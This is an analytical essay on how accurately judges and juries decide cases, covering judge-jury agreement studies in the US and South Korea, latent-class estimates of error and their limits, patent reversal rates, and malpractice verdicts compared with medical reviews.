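The American judges knew that their questionnaire answers would not send anyone to prison. Farrell points out that they may have weighed the evidence less carefully than they would in a bench trial, and that a judge who already knows the jury's verdict may be influenced by it. The National Center reduced that influence by asking for the judge's verdict before the jury returned. But in 79 cases the judge gave no hypothetical verdict. If judges tended to skip the hardest cases, the agreement rate is too high.

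In South Korea, judges give a real verdict in the same trials as juries. Since 2008, defendants in serious criminal cases have been able to request a jury, which gives an advisory verdict before the judges give the binding one. (Japan's lay judges sit on the same panel as professionals, so a Japanese trial produces only one verdict.) Kim, Park and colleagues (2013), in *Judge‐Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, found 91.4% agreement in the first three years. The jury alone favored acquittal in 7.4% of trials, and the judges alone did in 1.2%. As in America, the complexity of the evidence had no systematic effect on agreement. The strength of the evidence had no systematic effect in Korea either, whereas in the National Center's data judges and juries agreed in 95% of the trials in which jurors rated the evidence strong (6 or 7) and in only 68% of those they rated between 3 and 5.

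*Citizen Participation in Criminal Trials of Korea*, by Han and Park, reports that judges and juries agreed in 90.6% of the 574 jury trials held from 2008 to 2011. Judges convicted against the jury's advice in 50 trials and acquitted against it in 4. Over the first nine years of jury trials, the agreement rate was 93.1%, according to Supreme Court data reported by Shin Jong-cheol (신종철) for the legal news site LawFact. The rate ranged from 85.1% in Daejeon to 100% in Cheongju, where judges followed the jury in all 66 trials.

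Agreement is this high partly because some of the defendants had confessed. A defendant who confesses can still have a jury, which then helps with the sentence, and this happened in 167 of Han and Park's 574 trials. If none of the 54 disagreements came from those trials, judges and juries agreed in about 87% of the contested ones.

The two verdicts are also far from independent. Judges know what the jury decided and must explain any departure from it, as The Blue Roof's *Jury Trial Becoming a Haven for Sex Offenders* describes. The Supreme Court has favored respecting the jury's decision in several rulings, so the high agreement rate may partly reflect judges' deference. Judges can also influence juries, because jurors who are not unanimous must hear the judge's opinion before they vote again, and a simple majority is then enough.

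In 2026, for example, a Korean court convicted a former provincial vice-governor in line with a 4–3 jury vote, and the defense plans to challenge the majority rule on appeal (NewsTomato, *(단독)이화영 측, '술파티 의혹' 2심서 국민참여재판법 '위헌성' 다툰다*, 2026). The trial counts as agreement between judge and jury in the Korean statistics, although the jury might well have hung if unanimity had been required.

The Korean debate about juries has mostly relied on a cruder comparison. Edaily's *성범죄자 유리한 국민참여재판…무죄선고 일반 재판의 10배* (2026) reports that the acquittal rate for sex offenses is ten times as high in jury trials as in ordinary trials. But defendants choose whether to request a jury, and those with a better chance of acquittal may do so more often. Judges also make the final decision in both kinds of trial, so the difference does not show that juries and judges would disagree about the same defendant.

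### Who is right when they disagree

When a judge and a jury agree, they are right or wrong together, so only their disagreements can show which is more accurate. They disagreed in a quarter of the trials in the National Center's data. The difference in accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 25 percentage points in the judges' favor, if the judges were right in every disagreement, to 25 points in the juries' favor, if the juries were. The survey data alone cannot narrow that range, although Spencer and others have tried to narrow it by adding assumptions.

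Showing that either judges or juries are more accurate would not settle who should decide, because they make different kinds of mistakes. If judges had decided 100 of these trials and voted as they said they would, there would have been 19 new convictions and 6 new acquittals. Suppose the judge is factually right in a share *x* of each group, and count a false acquittal as 1 unit of harm and a false conviction as 10. The new convictions change the total harm by 190(1 − *x*) − 19*x*, and the new acquittals change it by 6(1 − *x*) − 60*x*. The sum, 196 − 275*x*, is negative only when *x* is above about 71%. Judges who were right in 60% of the disagreements would therefore be more accurate than the juries they replaced but would do more harm.

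## Estimating accuracy when the true verdict is unknown

If judges and juries are both usually right, they should usually agree, because a criminal trial has only two possible verdicts. Spencer used this idea to estimate accuracy from the rate of agreement. For the National Center's trials, he estimated that juries were right in 83–87% of cases and judges in 87–88%. These estimates all depend on an assumption about how often a judge and a jury make the same mistake, which cannot be checked with the survey data.

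### From agreement to accuracy

Excluding hung juries, judges and juries agreed in 77% of the National Center's trials. In each of the other 23%, either the judge or the jury must have been wrong. Even if they shared those errors equally, each was wrong in at least 11.5% of all trials, so the less accurate of the two was right at most 88.5% of the time.

They must also sometimes have agreed on the wrong verdict. To estimate how often, Spencer supposes that the judge and the jury are each right with probability *p* and err independently, so that a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely. They are then both right with probability *p*² and both wrong with probability (1 − *p*)². The agreement rate *r* is the sum:

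*r* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which gives *p* = ½(1 + √(2*r* − 1)).

An agreement rate of 77% gives a *p* of about 0.87. Kalven and Zeisel's trials from the 1950s, with 80% agreement, give 0.89.

The equation has a second solution, 0.13, because two adjudicators who were nearly always wrong would agree as often as two who were nearly always right. Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, imagines a court whose two judges decide every case wrongly in exactly the same way. The court is perfectly consistent, and appointing a third judge who is always right would make it less consistent. Nobody thinks real trials are that inaccurate, but agreement data alone cannot rule out the lower solution.

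If hung juries are excluded, judges and juries would agree in 62% of trials by chance alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, (*r* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *r* is the observed agreement rate and *c* is the rate expected by chance. Spencer estimates kappa at 0.38 for the National Center's trials and 0.47 for Kalven and Zeisel's. Both values count as fair to poor on a common scale.

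Spencer's formula for *p* makes no such correction. For a judge and a jury who convicted at random at the observed rates, the formula would give an accuracy of about 75%. If 72% of defendants were guilty, as he later estimates, the judge would be right in 64% of trials and the jury in 59%.

### Skill gaps and shared mistakes

Spencer recalculated jury accuracy under different assumptions about the gap in skill between judges and juries and the correlation of their errors. The table below gives some of his results for the National Center's trials, along with figures for judges and shared mistakes calculated from those results. Every row fits the observed agreement rate.

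| Assumption | Judge right | Jury right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal skill, independent errors | 87% | 87% | 2% |
| Judge better by 10 points, independent errors | 92% | 82% | 1% |
| Judge better by 20 points, independent errors | 98% | 78% | under 1% |
| Jury better by 10 points, independent errors | 82% | 92% | 1% |
| Equal skill, correlation adds 6.5 points of agreement | 82% | 82% | 7% |
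| Equal skill, correlation adds 11.5 points of agreement | 78% | 78% | 11% |

How often a judge and jury agree cannot by itself show which is more accurate. The agreement rate is the same whether the judge is right 92% of the time and the jury 82%, or the reverse.

Spencer describes 87% as an upper limit on the accuracy of juries, but this holds only if judges are at least as accurate. He finds that plausible because judges have more experience, know the law better and may see evidence that the jury does not. Those are reasonable grounds, but the 87% limit can't be used as evidence that judges are better, because it already assumes they are at least as accurate. Without that assumption, 87% is an upper limit only for whichever of the two is less accurate, and only if their errors are not negatively correlated.

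Positive correlation between the judge's and jury's errors lowers the accuracy estimates for both. If they are equally skilled and agree 77% of the time, each one's error rate is 11.5% plus the share of trials that both get wrong. Their errors are almost certainly correlated to some degree, because they hear the same witnesses and a case that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. In part of Kalven and Zeisel's data, the judges said whether the evidence was clear or close. Judge and jury agreed in 614 of 675 clear cases but only 307 of 516 close ones. Spencer's formula gives 87% accuracy for all these trials pooled. Applied separately, it gives 95% for the clear cases and 72% for the close ones. The average is 85%, so even this crude adjustment for difficulty lowers the estimate by two points.

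South Korea is a more extreme case. Kim and colleagues followed Spencer's approach, and his simple formula would give an estimated accuracy of nearly 96% from their 91.4% agreement rate, although much of that agreement may be due to deference.

### Models with a hidden verdict

To estimate the rates of false convictions and false acquittals separately, researchers use latent-class models. They assume that every defendant belongs to one of two groups that nobody observes directly (the "latent classes"), guilty or not guilty, and that judges and juries each have some chance of error with each group. They then compute the group sizes and error rates that make the observed verdicts most likely. Medical researchers evaluate diagnostic tests the same way when no test can show for certain who has the disease.

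Knowing the judge's and the jury's verdict in each trial is not enough to estimate how accurate either is. The shares of the four possible combinations of verdicts add up to 100%, so the data supply only three independent numbers. The model has five unknowns: the share of defendants who are guilty, and two error rates each for judges and juries. Poisson had a similar problem in *Recherches sur la probabilité des jugements* (1837). He could not estimate both how many defendants were guilty and how reliable a juror was from one conviction rate, but a change in 1831 to the majority required for conviction gave him a second rate.

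Joseph Gastwirth and Michael Sinclair (1998) estimated error rates from 411 burglary and car-theft trials in Kalven and Zeisel's survey. They assumed that each adjudicator's error rates were the same for both crimes but that the share of guilty defendants differed. The second crime therefore adds three observed numbers but only one unknown, which makes six of each, enough to solve for the unknowns. *On Measuring the Balance between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals* (Spencer, 2007) converts their results into overall error rates. Juries were wrong in 18% of burglary trials and 16% of car-theft trials, and judges in about 1% of both.

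Nearly all of the juries' estimated errors were false acquittals. Gastwirth and Sinclair estimated that judges had zero chance of convicting an innocent defendant, but with a standard error (roughly, the typical size of a chance error in an estimate) of 40 percentage points. When Spencer raised the figure to 40%, the judges' overall error rate rose only to 4% for burglary and 9% for car theft, still well below the juries', because so few defendants are innocent under the model. The assumption that juries err equally often in burglary and car-theft trials cannot be tested with these data.

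Spencer's own models of the National Center's trials do not need it. They add the judge's and the jury's ratings of the evidence as weak, medium or strong, which gives 36 observable combinations. He fitted them to the 271 trials with complete data. His preferred version gives these results, with standard errors in brackets:

| | Judges | Juries |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that are correct | 88% (4) | 83% (3) |
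| Innocent defendants convicted | 37% (9) | 25% (7) |
| Guilty defendants acquitted | 2% (2) | 14% (3) |
| Convictions that are false | 13% (5) | 10% (3) |
| Acquittals that are false | 7% (7) | 32% (9) |
| False convictions per 100 trials | 10.5 (3.7) | 7.1 (2.4) |
| False acquittals per 100 trials | 1.3 (1.4) | 9.8 (2.8) |

The judges' overall advantage is 5 points, with a standard error of 5. In the other version that Spencer considers usable, judges are right 87% of the time and juries 85%, a gap of 2 points with a standard error of 6. Either gap could easily be due to chance. The estimates suggest that judges are better at convicting the guilty and juries are better at acquitting the innocent, though the juries' advantage is at most about one and a half standard errors.

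The judges' estimated rate of false convictions stayed at 37% when Spencer reweighted the trials so that juries convicted slightly more often than judges. This was a check on whether the rate was high because the juries, the main comparison, were lenient.

By these estimates, judges are right in about 60% of their disagreements with juries, but they make 3.4 more false convictions per 100 trials. If a false conviction is counted as 10 times as bad as a false acquittal, as before, judges' errors cause about 106 units of harm per 100 trials and juries' errors about 81. Judges do less harm only if a false conviction is less than about 2.5 times as bad as a false acquittal. The comparison is uncertain because the difference in false convictions has a standard error of 3.0 per 100 trials.

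Spencer's results differ from Gastwirth and Sinclair's mainly for trials in which the jury acquits but the judge would have convicted. In Gastwirth and Sinclair's model of burglary and car-theft trials, judges hardly ever err, so the jury is nearly always wrong in such cases, whereas in Spencer's model the judge is often wrong. Neither study had independent evidence about who was guilty.

### How far to trust the hidden groups

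Researchers in other fields have tested latent-class models on data with known answers. Pepe and Janes (2007), in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, point out that the standard estimates have no basis if the tests' errors are not independent. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, describes Pepe and Janes's data on three hearing tests given to 666 people. For the first test, the model estimated that 13% of people with normal hearing would fail and 16% of people with impaired hearing would pass, but the true figures were 40% and 34%. The model also understated both error rates for the other two tests.

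In another example that Spencer discusses, researchers asked 954 University of Maryland graduates in three different ways whether they had ever received a failing or near-failing grade. According to the model, the first question missed 2% of the people who had, but university records showed that it missed 26%. People who forget or conceal a bad grade probably do so however the question is worded, so their answers agree and the model treats them as true.

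Misleading evidence that convinces both the judge and the jury could likewise make an innocent defendant look guilty in the model. *Too good to be true* (2016) shows that even rare shared errors can matter. If one police line-up in 10,000 is biased toward the suspect, ten witnesses who all pick the suspect are weaker evidence of guilt than three who do, because so much agreement is more likely to come from a biased line-up.

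Spencer's 2008 paper explains why latent-class estimates of error tend to be too low. The model infers the hidden groups from the adjudicators' own verdicts, so the groups usually match those verdicts better than the truth would. Spencer also calculated how much too high his earlier error rates could be, under some further assumptions and ignoring sampling error. The juries' 25% rate of convicting innocent defendants could be too high by less than one percentage point, but the judges' 37% could be too high by as much as 18 points. The true rates would then be at least about 25% for juries and at least 19% for judges, so judges may convict innocent defendants less often than juries do, even though the original estimates suggest the opposite.

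Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove a more general limit while studying panels of AI models that label text. If the models' errors can depend on each other in any way, the true share of items in each category could be anything from 0% to 100%, because the same labels could have come from models whose output was unrelated to the truth. The same mathematics applies to judges and juries.

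The solution is calibration, which means using cases with known answers to learn something about accuracy. Suppose juries convict in 70% of trials, and outside evidence shows that they convict at least 80% of guilty defendants and acquit at least 80% of innocent ones. Chen and colleagues' formula then implies that between 62.5% and 87.5% of defendants are guilty, regardless of how the errors are correlated.

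Spencer wanted his hidden groups to measure factual accuracy, but he thinks they probably mix factual and procedural guilt. For example, a guilty defendant whom both judge and jury acquit for lack of proof may end up in the "not guilty" group. If so, part of the juries' advantage with "innocent" defendants may come only from juries being better at acquitting people whose guilt the prosecution failed to prove. Spencer suggests comparing the model's classifications with trial transcripts and interviews.

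The estimates are also sensitive to a few unusual trials. In five of the 271, the jury rated the evidence as weak but convicted anyway. Without those five, the estimated share of innocent defendants whom juries convict falls from 25% to 17%. The National Center chose Los Angeles and Washington because their juries hung unusually often, and some other courts refused to take part. Spencer warns against applying his numbers to other trials, even in the same four places, and calls them "no basis for action other than future studies."

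### Adding observers and later behavior

Gastwirth and Sinclair proposed adding a third opinion, for instance from a retired judge who watches the trial. Spencer expects this to make the estimates less sensitive to the independence assumption. However, *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) shows that with three yes-or-no opinions, the standard model has seven unknowns and the data supply only seven numbers. This leaves no data to test whether the errors are independent. Allowing a hung jury as a third outcome or collecting evidence ratings, as Spencer also recommends, would supply more numbers. A retired judge is also a poor choice if judges tend to make the same mistakes, because the jury would look wrong when both judges were mistaken.

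More elaborate models allow for correlated errors, but the researcher still has to choose the form of the correlation. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, found that a wrong choice can bias the estimates and that, with only a few tests, the data may not reveal which choice is wrong. Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025), in *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*, compared three models on simulated medical data. The most flexible model did best overall, while the model that assumed independence did badly for most patterns of correlated error.

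Kanaya and Taylor (2025), in *Using a Special Regressor to Identify Type I and Type II Error*, avoid the problem of correlated errors by using only one decision-maker. They call Spencer's assumptions of equal skill and independence implausible. That is fair criticism of his simple formula, but his latent-class models let judges and juries differ in skill and assume only a form of independence.

Their own method uses defendants' fines for later crimes. They assume that defendants with very high later fines were almost certainly guilty in the original case, and that later fines are unrelated to the verdict once actual guilt is taken into account. If judges acquitted 30% of these defendants, for example, the false acquittal rate would be about 30%. If some of them were innocent, the true rate would be lower.

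In Virginia trials for minor offenses, Kanaya and Taylor estimate that between 18% and 42% of guilty defendants were acquitted, depending on the offense and the defendant's race and gender. Spencer estimated 2% for judges in felony trials. The cases are very different, but the size of the gap suggests that the estimates depend heavily on the method. Kanaya and Taylor also estimate that 40–70% of innocent defendants were convicted, but they advise against relying on this estimate. Their check contradicts the simplest assumption, that defendants with no later fines were innocent, and the assumption they use instead cannot be verified.

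*Judicial Errors*, a study of Canadian refugee appeals, finds that judges would disagree in at least 17% of appeals, and that the quality of their decisions improves with experience and declines with workload. But the study derives its measure of quality from disagreement among judges, so experienced judges may score better either because they are right more often or because they have come to make the same mistakes as their colleagues.

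## Appeal records of specialist and generalist judges

Researchers often use the reversal rate, the share of appealed rulings that a higher court overturns, as a rough measure of judges' accuracy. This method suits American patent law well because judges with very different amounts of patent experience decide the same kind of question, and one court, the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, hears nearly all the appeals. On the central question of what a patent covers, that court has reversed experienced judges about as often as inexperienced ones. Experience may help more with other patent issues, and it seems to save some time.

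### What a patent's words mean

A patent ends with "claims", sentences that define what the owner can stop others from making. Interpreting them is called claim construction. Schwartz (2009), in *Courting Specialization*, gives the example of a patent on a medical needle assembly with a "slot". Suppose the patent's drawing shows a slot of one width, and a competitor sells a needle with a wider one. The owner argues that a slot can be any width, so the competitor infringes, while the competitor argues that the word covers only the width in the drawing. The judge has to read "slot" as a person working in that field would have read it when the inventor applied for the patent, and the answer often decides the case. A broad reading is also risky for the owner, because a claim that covers any slot may cover older needles too, which would make the patent invalid.

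Juries used to construe patent claims. In *Markman v. Westview Instruments* (1996), the Supreme Court gave the job to judges, whom it thought "better suited" to it. Moore (2001) recounts in *Are District Court Judges Equipped to Resolve Patent Cases?* that when the case was before the Federal Circuit, one of its judges saw "simply no reason to believe" that judges were more qualified than juries to resolve complex technical issues. In 1999, Moore had asked corporate patent lawyers to rate, from 1 to 10, their confidence that juries and judges could understand the technology. Juries scored 3.7 and judges only 5.6.

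Moore also compared judges and juries in every patent trial from 1983 to 1999. Juries were more likely than judges to find infringement and to call it willful, and less likely to invalidate the patent. They also tended to decide every issue for the same side. She thought this supported the worry that juries decide patent cases on bias or emotion. But the patent owner is usually the one who demands a jury, so judges and juries probably tried different kinds of cases. Appeals cannot settle the question either, because juries give no reasons and the appeal court defers to their findings.

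Claim construction avoids the second problem. Judges have to explain their readings of patent claims, and for most of the period that researchers have studied, the Federal Circuit reviewed those readings from scratch. Since 2015 it has had to defer to some of the factual findings behind them. However, claim construction only allows judges to be compared with other judges.

### Do judges improve with practice?

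Moore collected 323 appeals on claim construction from 1996 to 2000. In 33% of them, the Federal Circuit held that the trial judge had misread the claims, and 81% of those mistakes were serious enough to undo the judgment.

If the trouble was inexperience, judges should have improved as the Federal Circuit corrected them. Schwartz (2008), in *Practice Makes Perfect?*, tested this with 952 appeal decisions from 1996 to mid-2007, nearly all of them on rulings by 453 district judges. (District courts are the general federal trial courts.) The Federal Circuit overturned the result because of a claim construction error in 29.7% of the cases. The rate hardly changed with the number of times it had reviewed the judge before:

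| Judge's earlier appeals on claim construction | Cases | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 453 | 29.6% |
| 1 | 197 | 27.4% |
| 2 | 106 | 30.2% |
| 3 | 56 | 28.6% |
| 4 | 30 | 50.0% |
| 5 or more | 72 | 27.8% |

The 50% figure comes from only 30 cases, and the differences in the table could easily be due to chance. Judges also did not clearly improve after their first reversal. The reversal rate was about the same for judges who had handled ten or fewer patent suits (26.3%) and those who had handled more than 150 (27.1%).

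These figures rule out a large improvement, but a smaller, useful one is still possible. With 72 cases in the most experienced group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 39%, so those judges might have been a third less likely than beginners to have a ruling overturned. Schwartz also did not adjust for differences between the cases, and judges who hear many patent cases may get harder ones.

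Kesan and Ball (2011), in *Judicial Experience and the Efficiency and Accuracy of Patent Adjudication*, studied 809 appealed rulings on patent issues of all kinds. Before any adjustment, the Federal Circuit fully upheld 61% of rulings by the five judges with the most patent experience and 62% of those by the top hundred. Kesan and Ball then adjusted for the district, the technology and the difficulty of the appeal, using a dissent among the appeal judges as a sign of difficulty. In a typical case, the predicted chance that the Federal Circuit would overturn at least part of a ruling fell from 26% for a judge with 11 patent cases to 19% for one with 60. Recent practice seemed to matter more, as the chance fell from 26% for a judge with 3 patent cases in the previous three years to 16% for one with 28. Years on the bench made no difference to the chance of reversal.

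The effect was largest for infringement rulings that did not depend on claim construction, where recent experience cut the predicted reversal rate from 45% to 15%. For claim construction, a judge's total patent experience had no effect, but recent experience lowered the rate from 48% to 33%.

Kesan and Ball call this "a real but moderate case" for a specialized patent trial court, which may be slightly generous. They tried two measures of experience and two definitions of reversal. When they combined all issues, experience reduced partial reversals but not complete ones, and their models left most of the variation in reversals unexplained. But the result for infringement held under both measures and both definitions, so it is the best evidence in these records that practice helps.

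### Judges who hear little but patents

The International Trade Commission is a federal agency that can block imports that infringe American patents, and more than 85% of its judges' cases are patent cases. Schwartz (2009) found that the Federal Circuit overturned the Commission's claim constructions about as often as those of the five district courts with the most such appeals, although lawyers had widely assumed that it seldom reversed the Commission's judges. From 1996 to mid-2008, it overturned the Commission's claim construction in 9 of 29 appeals (31.0%) and the district courts' in 30.7% of 348 appeals. The district courts' rates ranged from 20.0% in Delaware to 44.3% in central California.

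With only 29 appeals, the Commission's true rate could be from about 15% to 51%. The comparison group also had some experience with patent cases. Delaware's judges each received an average of 27 patent cases a year, compared with 4.4 for each of the Commission's judges, though the Commission's cases were less likely to settle.

The Commission's politically appointed members can also change a judge's reading before the Federal Circuit sees it. They did so in 10 of the 29 cases, and the Federal Circuit upheld six of the changed readings, so the judge's original reading was presumably wrong in those six. The Federal Circuit also overturned five readings that the Commission had left unchanged, which brings the specialist judges' errors to at least 11 in 29 cases, or 38%. Schwartz had found that generalist district judges also misread at least one term in 38% of their appealed cases.

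The Commission assigns a staff lawyer, often one with patent experience or an advanced technical degree, to argue for the public interest in every case. According to a study that Schwartz cites, the Commission's judges agreed with the staff lawyers on 66% of claim construction issues and 89% of other disputed issues. If people who spend their careers on patents disagree this often about claim construction, many claims may have more than one reasonable reading.

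### The Patent Pilot Program

Congress tried to build patent expertise among ordinary district judges with the Patent Pilot Program, a ten-year experiment that began in 2011. Judges in 14 districts could volunteer for extra patent cases, which the court could reassign to them from colleagues who had not volunteered. The program also paid for training and for law clerks with a scientific background. Its sponsors expected fewer reversals, on the theory, stated in the *Congressional Record*, that judges would improve with practice.

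Semet (2019), in *Specialized Trial Courts in Patent Litigation*, examined 434 appealed rulings from the first five years of the Patent Pilot Program. The Federal Circuit was no less likely to overturn pilot judges than other judges, in full or in part. This remained true when Semet matched pilot cases with similar cases before other judges. A government review found that the Federal Circuit fully upheld about 72% of rulings from both groups, although pilot judges finished their cases 8% faster.

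The estimate is imprecise, however. By Semet's figures, a pilot judge's odds of a full reversal could be anywhere from about a third to about twice those of a comparable colleague. The difference in experience was also modest. Over five years, the median pilot judge held seven claim construction hearings and the median non-pilot judge three. The non-pilot group also included judges in Delaware, the second most popular district for patent suits. The program therefore gave its volunteers some extra practice, but much less expertise than a career in patents or a degree in engineering would.

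### Learning or deference?

District judges occasionally sit on the Federal Circuit as visitors, and this experience did go with fewer reversals. Semet found that the court was 11% less likely to overturn former visitors' decisions in full and 15% less likely to overturn them in part.

Visitors may learn how the appeal court reads patents, or the appeal judges may be more reluctant to overturn someone they have worked with. If visitors were learning, other ways of learning what the court wants, such as having it review one's own rulings, should also help, but Schwartz found no sign that they do. Mark Lemley and Shawn Miller first reported the effect in 2016, for claim construction. Semet recounts that they took account of how long each judge had served and concluded that the cause was "a personal connection" and not experience.

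A third possibility is that the Federal Circuit invites judges whose work it already respects. Semet's model compares visitors with other judges, so it can't exclude this. If Lemley and Miller are right, though, a judge's reversal rate can fall without any change in the quality of the judge's rulings. That might also explain part of Kesan and Ball's result for infringement, since the appeal court is supposed to defer to many findings on that issue and may defer more readily to a judge with a reputation in patent law.

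### What a reversal measures

Moore acknowledged in a footnote that her data tested whether judges construe claims "in the manner desired by the Federal Circuit." An appeal court can be wrong, and its mistakes make differences in skill harder to see. Suppose a trial judge is right with probability *p* and the appeal court with probability *q*, with independent errors as in Spencer's formula. The appeal court then reverses whenever exactly one of them is right:

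reversal rate = *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*

If a trial judge and an appeal court are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the court will reverse 32% of the judge's rulings. A trial judge who is right 90% of the time makes half as many mistakes, but the same court will still reverse 26% of that judge's rulings. Schwartz's sample was too small to detect a gap of six percentage points in reversal rates among his most experienced judges. If the appeal court were right only half the time, the trial judge's skill would not affect the reversal rate.

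A judge can also lower their reversal rate by learning to copy the appeal court's mistakes. If both readings of "slot" are reasonable, neither is a mistake, and a reversal shows only which one the appeal judges preferred.

Reversals seem to depend a good deal on the Federal Circuit's own preferences. The court overturned 41.6% of claim construction cases in 2004 but only 19.4% in 2006. Trial judges are unlikely to have improved that much in two years, but in 2005 the Federal Circuit had restated its approach to claim construction in *Phillips v. AWH*. Polk Wagner and Lee Petherbridge found that the court's judges followed two different methods, and that the choice of judges for a panel affected how the panel interpreted the patent. Schwartz offers three explanations for why experience did not help, but reversal rates are not enough to distinguish them: claim construction may have no determinate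 answer, trial judges may be unable or unwilling to learn it, or the Federal Circuit may teach it badly.

### The cases that never reach the appeal court

About 92% of the patent cases in Semet's data had no appeal, or had one that was dismissed or settled. Even if the appeal court is always right, the lack of appeal rulings in these cases can hide a large difference in skill. Suppose a specialist and a generalist each decide 100 cases. Losers in both courts appeal nine in ten of the wrong rulings, but they appeal fewer of the specialist's correct rulings than the generalist's because they trust the specialist more.

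| | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rulings | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong rulings appealed | 9 | 18 |
| Correct rulings appealed | 21 | 42 |
| **Reversal rate** | **9 of 30 (30%)** | **18 of 60 (30%)** |

The generalist makes twice as many mistakes and has the same reversal rate.

Settlement can also give equally accurate judges different reversal rates. Suppose two judges would each decide 20 out of 100 cases wrongly, and every loser appeals. The first judge rules on all 100 cases, so the reversal rate is 20%. The second judge persuades people with hopeless cases to settle, and 40 cases that this judge would have decided correctly never reach a ruling. The appeal court then hears 60 cases and reverses 20 of them, or 33%. The second judge has a much higher reversal rate, even though the settlements saved 40 sets of litigants the cost of an appeal.

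In Semet's data, the appeal rate was 10.2% in northern California and 1.9% in eastern Texas, where few cases reached a judgment. Pilot judges had more cases end by agreement between the parties than other judges did, though much of that difference came from eastern Texas.

Schwartz and Semet both give a reason to worry less about which cases are appealed. A large patent suit costs millions of dollars before trial and usually has much more at stake, so an appeal is cheap by comparison and the loser will often file one whoever the judge was. This is a fair argument about appeals, but it does not address settlements before judgment, which remove far more cases.

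### Judges trained in science

Most of this evidence concerns judges who know patent law rather than engineering. Only one of the Commission judges Schwartz studied had worked with patents before joining, and most had no scientific background. Semet tried to include district judges' scientific training in the analysis but dropped it because so few had any. Economic theory predicts that technical training should matter most when credentialed experts disagree, but that prediction is still largely untested in these records.

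Some Federal Circuit judges have technical degrees and were patent lawyers before their appointment. Banks Miller and Brett Curry studied how the court's judges voted on whether inventions were too obvious to patent. Semet reports that the experts appointed by President Clinton voted to invalidate patents 55% of the time, compared with 25% for those appointed by President Reagan. Among judges without this expertise, politics had no significant effect. One explanation is that experts care more about patent policy and so have stronger views to act on. Unless the two groups of experts heard very different cases, they cannot both have been reliably right.

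Several institutions rely much more heavily on technical training, but their appeal records are even harder to interpret. The judges of the US Patent Trial and Appeal Board, which reconsiders patents the patent office has already granted, must by law have scientific ability as well as legal knowledge. The Federal Circuit hears appeals from the Board too, but it must accept the Board's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them, so a low reversal rate would partly reflect that deference. The Board can also cancel a patent under the ordinary civil standard of proof, which is lower than the standard at trial, so the Board and a trial court can reach opposite results on the same patent without either making a mistake.

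In Germany, ordinary civil courts decide patent infringement, and the Federal Patent Court decides whether the patent is valid. Its validity panels have two lawyers and three technically trained judges. Appeals go to the Federal Court of Justice, where all the judges are lawyers. A reversal there means that lawyers disagreed with a panel made up mostly of scientists and engineers, so reversals are a poor measure of whether scientists and engineers are more accurate.

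The Unified Patent Court, which opened in 2023 and serves many EU countries, also mixes the two professions. Its local panels start with three lawyers and add a technical judge when the parties ask for one or when the panel has to rule on validity. Comparing panels with and without a technical judge would be misleading, because the cases with one are likely to be more technical. Many of the technical judges work part-time and still practice as patent attorneys, so they bring current knowledge of the technology but may have conflicts of interest.

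### The case for and against specialization

The best-supported benefit of specialization is speed, and even that is small among district judges. Kesan and Ball estimated that a judge with 21 patent cases in the last three years would finish a new one about a month (roughly 10% of the median duration) sooner than a judge with only one. Experienced judges' cases were, if anything, slightly more likely to end in a ruling, so the difference did not come from pushing the parties to settle. The International Trade Commission took about 14 months to decide a case when district courts took 26, but it has no juries and its rules require quick decisions.

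A second argument for specialist courts is that they make the law more consistent. When many courts interpret the same law differently, a company with a weak claim can look for the court that reads the law most favorably. Concentrating the cases in one court prevents this. Kesan and Ball conclude that the Federal Circuit has largely succeeded in making patent law more uniform, though Wagner and Petherbridge's finding that results depended on the panel suggests that it was not yet fully uniform.

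Critics of specialized courts fear that judges who hear only patent cases may lose touch with related areas such as antitrust and contract law, and may grow confident enough in their own expertise to discount expert testimony. Specialist judges may also come to share the goals of the agency or industry they deal with every day. Posner thought that generalist judges would be more independent for this reason. Interest groups also have more to gain from influencing appointments to a court that decides only their cases.

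The evidence on capture is mixed. Lemley and two colleagues found in 2014 that judges with more patent experience were less likely to rule for the patent owner on infringement, but their rulings on validity did not differ. Most of the change appeared after a modest number of cases. This does not look like capture by patent owners, though it may benefit the companies they sue. In eastern Texas, however, patent owners could in effect choose their judge by choosing where in the district to file, and one judge there closed about 5,000 patent cases in five years. Random assignment would limit this, but it is hard to combine with a small group of specialists.

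The law professor Arti Rai has proposed that trial judges specialize, because they need technical knowledge to find facts, and that judges with a broader outlook hear appeals, because appeal courts develop the law. The American patent system mostly does the opposite, with generalist judges at trial and specialist judges on appeal.

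## Verdicts checked against medical reviewers, later science and DNA

Researchers can check some verdicts against evidence from outside the courts, such as doctors' reviews of the medical care, later scientific studies, or DNA tests on old evidence, whereas an appeal only adds the opinions of more judges. Malpractice verdicts match doctors' reviews about 70% of the time, and most of the mismatches favor the doctor who was sued. Judges did better than several juries on whether Bendectin causes birth defects, but they also let prosecutors use bite-mark comparison for decades without evidence that it worked. DNA testing has exposed many false convictions, but it hasn't shown whether judges or juries make more of them.

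### Malpractice trials and the doctors who reviewed them

In a malpractice case, the jury must decide whether a doctor's care was substandard and whether it injured the patient. Other doctors can answer much the same questions from the medical records.

Mark Taragin and colleagues (1992) studied 8,231 closed claims from a New Jersey insurer, as Peters (2002) recounts in *The Role of the Jury in Modern Malpractice Law*. The insurer's medical consultants had labeled each claim "defensible", "indefensible" or "unclear" when it arrived. The verdict could not have influenced them because they did this before any trial, but they had limited information, and Taragin's team suspected them of leniency toward fellow doctors.

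Studdert, Mello and colleagues recruited their own reviewers for *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (2006). The reviewers spent an average of 1.6 hours on each of 1,452 closed claims from five insurers and rated, from 1 to 6, their confidence that a medical error had caused the patient's injury. A score of 4 or more meant that this was more likely than not, which matches the civil standard of proof. These reviewers had fuller files than Taragin's, but could also see in them how each case had ended.

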